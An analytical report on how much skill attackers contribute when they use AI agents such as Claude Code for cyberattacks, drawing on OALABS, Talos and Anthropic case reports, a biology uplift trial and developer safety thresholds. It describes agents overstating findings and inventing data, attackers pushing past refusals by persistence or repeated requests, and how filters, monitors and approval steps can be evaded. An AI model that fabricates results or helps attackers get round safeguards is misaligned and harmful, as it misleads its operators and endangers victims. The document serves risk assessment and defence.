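The question about taking control comes from flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a commentator's blog post that quotes it with its spelling mistakes. Someone who knew nothing about hacking would probably not think to ask it, so the attacker may have been slightly more than a novice. But the knowledge may not have been the attacker's own, because BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (2026) reports OALABS's suggestion that another AI may have written some of the prompts. The public examples are also limited to those somebody found worth quoting, so we can't use them to estimate how common each kind of input was.

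Whether this attacker was only a trigger depends on what we count as one session. If an attacker starts 1,000 sessions with one order each and types nothing else, d is zero in every session, because the stand-in inherits the opening request. But if the whole campaign counts as one session, the other 999 orders become interventions, and a stand-in that replied "continue" after the first order would have had no second target to attack. So the attacker could have contributed almost nothing to the technical work in each session and still have been essential to the campaign.

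Persistence also mattered within sessions. The models recorded only ten policy violations, and the attacker usually got the work done anyway. BGR describes one request that Claude never carried out. A script that answered refusals with "continue" might not have got past them.

The attacker was much less successful at making money. Claude estimated the value of the stolen data and eventually suggested ways to profit from it, but Help Net Security reports that the logs don't confirm any earnings. BGR says that an attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency failed. The attacker could have sold data outside the logged sessions. Whether the attacker succeeded therefore depends on the goal, since the logs show repeated break-ins at companies but no known profit. The attacker was also careless, and once asked Claude to edit a résumé that contained their full name.

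Some of the recovered prompts were written by a software developer, not the attacker. OALABS found that the attacker had copied the Claude installation and its session history from the developer's server. Sorting the sessions by date showed when the attacker arrived, but both people used the same installation for a time. An analyst would have to separate the sessions from that period by content to avoid crediting the attacker with some of the developer's skill.

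### What Talos found about skill

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, drew a different lesson in August 2026 after analysing prompt logs that attackers had left on computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. It concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. Unskilled people could produce tools that technically worked, but could do little to improve them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) summarises the finding as novices struggling to get beyond creating the tools for an attack.

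One such person, who seemed to understand little about programming, had a model build software to overwhelm websites with traffic. The model supplied a basic version but then began to object, and the person had to argue with it for every later repair. Another person kept telling a model to "be creative" and find serious flaws, without suggesting where to look, and the results were mostly disappointing. In the coding scheme, such a prompt is a steering message with no information.

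The most revealing case is the operator of a bulk-mail business, whom Talos rates as intermediate to advanced at handling mail but novice to intermediate at software development. Over five sessions they left nearly all the engineering to the agent, sometimes with no more instruction than "u do it". But they knew what mail statistics should look like, and noticed something was wrong when a report showed 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered. They repeatedly made the agent look for faults in its own earlier work, and once asked it to reconstruct who had changed what and when.

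Objecting to those figures counts as correcting an error, and it takes knowledge of mail but not of code. The invented novice needed neither, because the training site marked the answer wrong. Here, nothing flagged 2,050 deliveries out of 2,050 as implausibly high, and a stand-in would have replied "continue". If false statistics were holding the project back, the operator was probably essential to correcting them.

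But noticing errors did not make the platform reliable. A check that helps mail providers verify the sender kept failing throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit the messages. Talos also found that the agent spent a substantial part of the sessions fixing problems it had caused.

In another case, Talos recovered the instruction and permission files of a French-speaking operator who was collecting passwords and other credentials, but no transcript. The operator had used the permission file to approve 121 command patterns in advance. Even with a full transcript, a count of approvals might therefore have been close to zero, although the operator had authorised a great deal.

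The instruction file told the agent how thoroughly to work, when to start extra research agents and how to record its results. If the operator had typed these instructions during a session, most would count as steering messages. Because they were already in place, a stand-in would inherit them along with the opening request, and they would add nothing to d. A researcher who wanted to measure their value would need another arm without the files. (The operation had only limited success: the operator's list contained 9,180 hosts, and the recovered files include data from 54 of them.)

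AI logs recovered from a criminal's servers don't necessarily show how the crime was committed. Talos examined the servers of someone who had used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Payment records confirmed that the scheme had earned money, but the AI conversations were about maintaining servers and fixing software. Talos found nothing in them that directly connected the AI with the mining tools, so it would be a mistake to credit the agent with the scheme's success.

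These cases are more informative than Talos's general conclusion about skill, because Talos judged people's skill largely from the same files that recorded their results. For example, its evidence that the French-speaking operator was a modest programmer includes faults in code that AI had helped write. Treating poor results as evidence of low skill will make low skill seem to cause them. Talos also chose its examples to show the range of what it had found, so they can't be used to compare success rates.

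### Skilled operators who did very little

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign run by a well-resourced group sponsored by the Chinese state, rather than by novices. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

In one example from the report, Claude worked for between one and four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. The person therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the combined time. In a shorter account with the same title, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

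By these measures, the state group's operators could look as uninvolved as the OALABS attacker. But the measures leave out the framework the group built in advance, which divided the work among agents and tracked progress. They also count every approval equally. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its results carefully. A stand-in would have approved the false findings along with the true ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many false findings the operators caught, so we don't know how much their checking contributed.

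By September 2026, Anthropic was arguing that such expertise had become less important. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" in a list of trends. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a lone political activist targeted 42 organisations and gained internal access to at least 14.

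The report's evidence is mostly about how much skilled labour an attack needs. Anthropic argues that individuals and small groups ran campaigns that until recently would have required many skilled operators. That doesn't show that the remaining people were unskilled, because a campaign that once needed ten experts could now need one and still be too hard for a novice. One case involved Russian espionage, and another involved a group with two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company.

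Anthropic also says that people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. In several of the most serious compromises, a human directed every step. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in an operation that ran two campaigns at once. One was automated and attacked websites around the world. In a single run, it covered 4,708 targets and reached the administration panels of 429. The other relied on manual work against Ukrainian energy companies and other critical infrastructure. The operator may have thought that human judgement was more useful on carefully chosen targets, or may have been unwilling to trust an agent with them.

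### How Anthropic scores the operator and the model

Anthropic has also tried to separate the operator's skill from the model's help across many accounts. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a score out of 100:

| Component | Maximum points | What it measures |
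|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | The actor's intent, technical sophistication, attempts to avoid detection, and signals from threat intelligence |
| Vulnerability | 35 | The model's capacity to enable the harm, and the risk of the interface |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

The operator's skill counts towards the threat component. Claude grades it from the account's prompts and tool use, considering how much expertise the work required, how skilled the operator seemed and whether the tools were custom-made. The model's contribution counts mainly towards the vulnerability component.

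Guru and colleagues then removed technical sophistication from the total score, so that they would not be comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between sophistication and the rest of the score. The square of 0.28 is about 0.08, so differences in sophistication account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues conclude that an actor's technical skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift AI provides.

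The separation is imperfect because much of an agent's tool use is the model's own work, so an unskilled person whose agent chose advanced tools could receive a high grade for skill. The rest of the score doesn't measure uplift directly either. It includes potential consequences as well as actual ones, gives more points for interfaces that can automate actions, and doesn't compare what happened with what the same person would have achieved without Claude. The low correlation therefore shows that Anthropic's grades for skill and risk are only loosely related, but it is much weaker evidence about whether skilled people succeed more often.

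Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They report more low- and mid-skilled actors using models in live operations, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once we ask which outcome each claim concerns:

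| Source | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OALABS | The agent supplied much of the technical work that the attacker could not | Access to companies' systems |
| Talos | Existing skill largely determines the results | How well the tools worked, and whether their makers could improve them |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers | The scale and complexity that a few people can manage |
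| Guru and colleagues | Skill is a weak predictor of uplift | A score for risk, including potential harm |

OALABS and Talos could both be right. Suppose a novice breaches no companies in a year without an agent and 14 with one, while an expert goes from 10 to 100. The agent lets the novice breach companies without expertise, but it also widens the gap between the novice and the expert from 10 breaches to 86.

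Talos's claim about skill conflicts with Anthropic's September report, which says that the main difference between smaller criminal groups and state-sponsored ones is now intent rather than sophistication. If Talos is right, groups with the same agent and intent but different skill should still get different results. The public cases can't settle this, because nobody measured the attackers' skill independently or gave them the same targets.

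The number of breaches is a poor measure of what an attacker contributed. The OALABS attacker and the activist described by Anthropic each got into at least 14 organisations. The activist combined the stolen data with earlier leaks and published a search service for exposing people linked to a political movement. The OALABS attacker is not known to have earned anything and was easily identified. The activist may have been more skilled, or may just have had a clearer idea of what to do with the data.

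### Whose logs become public

Most of these logs became public because an attacker made a mistake. The OALABS attacker ran agents on someone else's server, and CyberXero left a working directory open to the internet. A Talos researcher told Axios that Talos's material also came from attackers' security errors. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes another operation, with more than 900 successful exploits, that left a server exposed. Careful attackers, who are probably more skilled on average, are therefore underrepresented. Some skilled attackers are careless too, as Talos's examples show, but we can't determine from recovered logs what proportion of attackers are novices.

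An attacker who ran a model on their own hardware could still leave logs, although the flyingpenguin post argues that they would leave none. OALABS got its logs from a disk, and agent software can save sessions there whichever model it uses. However, no AI company would have a copy, so investigators would have to find the attacker's machine to get the logs.

Failed attacks are even less visible, because without a breach there is usually no victim to call in investigators. The OALABS case shows that a person with little skill can get into companies with an agent, but we can't tell from it whether half of such people succeed or only one in a thousand. AI companies' records are valuable because these companies can see failed attempts on their own services. For example, Anthropic's September report describes an attacker who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and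 failed every time. But Anthropic says it selected the report's cases because they were notable or new, not because they were typical.

Selection can also hide a relationship between skill and harm. Imagine 100 malicious accounts:

| Operator | Serious harm | Little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 40 | 10 |
| Unskilled | 10 | 40 |

Among all 100 accounts, 80% of the skilled operators do serious harm, compared with 20% of the unskilled ones. Now suppose investigators notice an account only if its operator is skilled or it does serious harm. They miss the 40 unskilled accounts that do little harm. All ten remaining unskilled accounts do serious harm, so skill appears to make people less dangerous. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the techniques. That filter is probably much milder than the one in this example, but it could have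 lowered their correlation in the same way.

The organisations that publish these analyses also have a stake in the results. Anthropic decides which cases to release, has its own model grade the operators, and can't see what attackers do with other companies' models. A dramatic case makes its models look powerful and its investigators effective, but also shows that its safeguards failed, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Cisco sells security products, and the Talos researcher advised companies to build their own protections instead of trusting those in AI models. OALABS had no model to defend, which makes its account a useful check on Anthropic's.

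All of these accounts also lag behind the technology, so we can learn little from the logs about how much skill an attacker would need with the best current models. The OALABS attacker used Claude Opus 4.5, which was at least a generation old when the report came out. In Anthropic's September report, the only misuse involving its stronger Fable or Mythos models was one case of distillation, which means training another model on their outputs.

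## What does the answer imply for estimates of misuse risk?

The captured logs show that some people with little skill have broken into companies with an agent. To estimate how much harm such people could do, we also need to know how many of them there are, how often they try and how often they succeed. A simple model multiplies these numbers for each level of skill and adds up the results:

expected successes = Σ n<sub>k</sub> × a<sub>k</sub> × p<sub>k</sub>,

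where n<sub>k</sub> is the number of people at skill level k who try to do a particular kind of harm, a<sub>k</sub> is the number of attempts each of them makes, and p<sub>k</sub> is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose that 100 experts and 10,000 novices make one attempt each:

| Group | People | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Novices without AI | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
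| Novices with AI, as essential components | 10,000 | 0.03 | 300 |
| Novices with AI, as triggers of an agent that succeeds half the time | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 |

Even without AI, the novices produce twice as many successes as the experts because there are so many more of them. If AI triples each novice's chance of success but novices must still supply something most of them lack, they add 200 successes. If the agent needs only an opening request from them, they add 4,900.

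The total depends on the agent's success rate, not just on the novice's label. It is high whenever the agent does well without skilled help, whether or not a novice improves on that a little. If the agent succeeded 50% of the time with the stand-in and 60% with a novice, the novices would be essential components and the total would be 6,000. A trigger whose agent succeeds 1% of the time, however, is no more dangerous than a novice without AI.

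The number of people who try is probably the hardest term to estimate, and AI could change it too. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, December 2025) reported that better models could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out cyberattacks. Some of those people may never have tried because they expected to fail. If another 10,000 novices tried, the last row of the table would double.

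Successes also differ in how much harm they cause. If an expert's success caused 100 times as much harm as a novice's, the 50 expert successes would cause as much harm as the 5,000 novice successes.

### Human attention as a limit on scale

The table is based on one attempt per person, but people with agents can make many. Someone with T hours available can run T/h operations if each needs h hours of their attention. Reducing h from four hours to twenty minutes raises the number of operations they can run in an eight-hour day from two to 24. If each operation has a 50% chance of success, the expected number of successes rises from one a day to 12.

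This matters even if novices remain useless. If an agent cut the attention each operation needed from four hours to twenty minutes, the 100 experts would go from 100 successes a day to 1,200. A risk assessment that measured only whether AI helps novices would miss the whole increase.

Supervising each operation less closely may also lower its chance of success. But if that chance fell from 50% to 10%, 24 operations would still produce 2.4 successes a day, compared with one from two carefully supervised operations. An attacker who doesn't care which targets they compromise has good reason to accept the lower rate.

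Attention hardly limits a novice who only triggers the agent. At one minute per opening request, they could start 480 operations in eight hours, but they would run into other limits first, such as the cost of running the agent, which would be $2,400 at $5 an operation. The operations would also tend to succeed or fail together, because they all rely on the same agent. If the agent succeeds half the time, the expected number of successes is still 240, but a day with almost none, or with nearly 480, is much more likely than if the operations were independent.

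### Does a trigger still contribute something important?

One objection is that calling someone a trigger makes them sound dispensable, when an attack depends on them for the intent to do harm, the target, the money to pay for the agent and sometimes access, such as a stolen password.

The other requirements matter too, but none of them is a technical skill. In the model, they mostly determine how many people try and how often, while technical skill determines how likely each attempt is to succeed. If lack of skill has been stopping most people who already meet the other requirements, an agent that replaces the skill removes that barrier.

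Other requirements, such as money and access, may still be scarce. Suppose only one in 50 of the 10,000 novices has them. The agent then produces 100 successes instead of 5,000. But the same restriction would reduce the successes of novices without AI from 100 to two, so the agent still multiplies the harm by 50. Scarce money or access therefore lowers the total harm we should expect, but doesn't imply that AI makes little difference.

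Choosing a target is harder to separate from skill. An expert may know which of two companies has weaker defences and name it in the opening request. The stand-in starts from the same request, so the expert would count as a trigger even though their knowledge decided the outcome. Testers who want to know what novices could do should therefore start agents from requests written by novices.

### When the hands-on work stays with the person

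Whether a person can do no more than start the agent also depends on the field. An agent could carry out almost every step of RAND's security challenges, but in a laboratory without robots, a person has to handle the equipment.

The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows how much the novice's contribution can matter. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus. One group could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety classifiers turned off, while the other had only the internet. Only about 5% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, a slightly lower share than in the internet-only group.

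AI did seem to help people get further. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others (P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance). In a pooled analysis of the tasks, AI was estimated to make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The help was more with starting than with finishing, like the onboarding effect in RAND's trial.

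The stand-in, a script that types "continue", would have scored zero on these tasks because they require handling lab equipment. Every success therefore required the novice, but the trial did not find a clear contribution from the AI.

A test of the AI alone could greatly overstate misuse risk if it covered only the written part of the work. Suppose a project has a planning stage, which a novice gets right 20% of the time, and a practical stage, which they get right 5% of the time. Their chance of completing both is 1%. If AI raises their success rate at planning to 90% but doesn't help with the practical stage, their overall chance is still only 4.5%, but a benchmark of planning questions would give a score of 90%.

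Experts also expected AI to help much more than it did in the trial. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the group without AI and 27% of the group with it would complete the core tasks. In the model, these forecasts give 1,500 extra successes for every 10,000 novices, but the trial found no increase. This is a reason for caution about risk estimates that rely on expert judgement, although the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

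They also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models, more practised users or automated laboratory equipment could improve the odds of success. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the steps into a complete project. Half of the participants also came from biological fields, so they were not a cross-section of the public. The 5% figure therefore should not be used as the chance that a novice could make a weapon.

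### What each answer means for testing

If novices only start the agent, testing the agent alone measures the danger directly, provided the test covers the whole task. An uplift study may understate the danger because its participants can give up, misunderstand the results or interfere with work that was going well. We have already seen novices with AI score below the models working alone. A real attacker could avoid some of those losses by letting the agent work alone.

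The test must also give the agent everything an attacker could buy for it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company tries to use suitable supporting software and computing power in its evaluations for this reason. Results also go out of date quickly. Axios reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. Researchers can repeat a test of an agent for each new model, but a trial with people takes months.

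If novices are essential components, testing the agent alone understates the danger, and an average over novices may hide which of them create it. Suppose an agent never completes a task by itself, and 99% of novices can't help it, but the other 1% raise its success rate to 60%. If 10,000 novices made one attempt each, about 60 would succeed. Yet a trial with 75 randomly chosen novices would have a 47% chance of including nobody who could help the agent. Researchers therefore need to study a wide range of people and look closely at the few who do well.

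Small improvements also take far larger studies to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and recommend that studies have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. A study would need about 1,270 people in each arm to detect a rise from 1% to 3% with that reliability, but 20 in each arm would be plenty for a rise from 1% to 50%. The 200 extra successes in the component case are therefore much easier to miss than the 4,900 in the trigger case.

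They give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting. Whether that is strict enough depends on how many people would try, because tripling the chance of success could matter a great deal if millions tried. They also recommend testing whether an effect is small enough to be acceptable, instead of treating a non-significant result as evidence of safety. In the laboratory trial, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success with AI to success without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling.

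To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using older trials to work out how uplift varies with benchmark scores, then forecasting uplift from each new model's scores. This could work while people's use of AI stays roughly the same. But a forecast based on novices with chatbots would probably fail once agents carry out the steps themselves, because the novices' mistakes would no longer limit the result in the same way.

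### How developers word their thresholds

The main AI developers have published capability thresholds at which they intend to apply stronger safeguards. None of the thresholds below uses the terms "essential component" and "trigger", but the wording often fits one better than the other:

| Threshold | What the model can do | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Give "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Essential component |
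| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or use equipment to make one without human intervention | Essential component, or trigger |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations | Either |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Trigger |
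| Anthropic, known types of chemical and biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Essential component |
| Anthropic, new types of chemical and biological weapon | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Essential component |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Either |
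| Google, cyber | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Either |

OpenAI's wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Anthropic's from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). An agent that did all the work would presumably also cross the thresholds about helping people. But a company that reads "help" literally might run only uplift studies, which could understate what such an agent can do.

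"Novice" also has a broader meaning in these documents than it does here. OpenAI uses it for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A model could cross either threshold by helping science graduates, even if it were useless to people with no training.

The number of people who must benefit is just as unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices (one in 10,000) or all of them.

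Google's wording is closest to the model at the start of this section, because expected harm depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021. Human attention is most clearly relevant to OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, because a shortage of people to run attacks is one of the bottlenecks to scaling them.

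OpenAI has already released a model that crosses one of its Critical thresholds. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had confirmed that it had, saying that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". This is a weaker description than "without human intervention", since a person might still have to guide some steps, so we can't tell from it whether a novice would be only a trigger. Finding out would require comparing novices with the stand-in on similar tasks.

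The thresholds may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels.

### Where safeguards would act

A safeguard can act on the opening request, on the session once it is under way, or on things the attacker needs from outside the agent. Developers already use several of the first two kinds. On its scaling policy web page, Anthropic (2026) lists four layers it planned in 2024: access controls, classifiers that check prompts and responses in real time, slower monitoring that looks for threats afterwards, and rapid responses to newly discovered ways around the safeguards. Google's list includes verifying users and moderating accounts.

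If the person is only a trigger, blocking the opening request prevents everything that would have followed. A filter that blocked 90% of harmful requests would cut the 5,000 successes to 500 if everyone gave up after one refusal. But if each person tried up to ten times and the filter's decisions were independent, 65% of people would get a request through, leading to nearly 3,260 successes. Filters therefore work much better when the company also suspends accounts that keep trying. But many harmful requests will look harmless, so a company may also limit who can use the most dangerous capabilities. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a limited group of testers would be able to use Astra's full power. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber activity in the version it released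 broadly on 3 September.

During the session, a novice who is an essential component gives the monitors more evidence, because each correction or change of approach may reveal what the person wants. A novice who is only a trigger may type nothing after the opening request, so the monitors have to judge the agent's actions instead. OpenAI did this when it introduced monitors for Astra inside the company. They read the model's reasoning and could prompt a security team to review and interrupt risky activity. Review has to start quickly because an unattended agent could otherwise finish first. Requiring a human to approve dangerous steps would do little to stop a willing attacker, who could use a script to approve everything.

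Safeguards on one company's agent also lose much of their value if people can switch to another. Google says its own framework will be effective only if other developers provide similar protection. If 10% of the 10,000 novices had an equally capable agent without safeguards, they would succeed 500 times even if every other company blocked every harmful request.

Safeguards outside the agent don't have this weakness. A supplier who refuses to sell dangerous materials to an unverified customer stops that purchase whichever model the customer used. The same is true of a company that fixes a software flaw before anyone exploits it. In their documents, the developers mainly describe supporting other people's work on these measures. Anthropic plans to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to new biological threats early, and OpenAI promises to contribute to pandemic preparedness and better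 cyberdefence.

The best place to intervene depends on what the attacker still needs. In biology, the person must obtain materials and do practical work, so others could stop them at several points outside the agent. In a cyberattack, the person who triggers the agent may need only an account, some money and a target, so the target's own defences are the main safeguard outside the agent. If better defences halved the agent's chance of success, the novices' 5,000 successes would fall to 2,500, and the reduction would also apply to agents with no safeguards.
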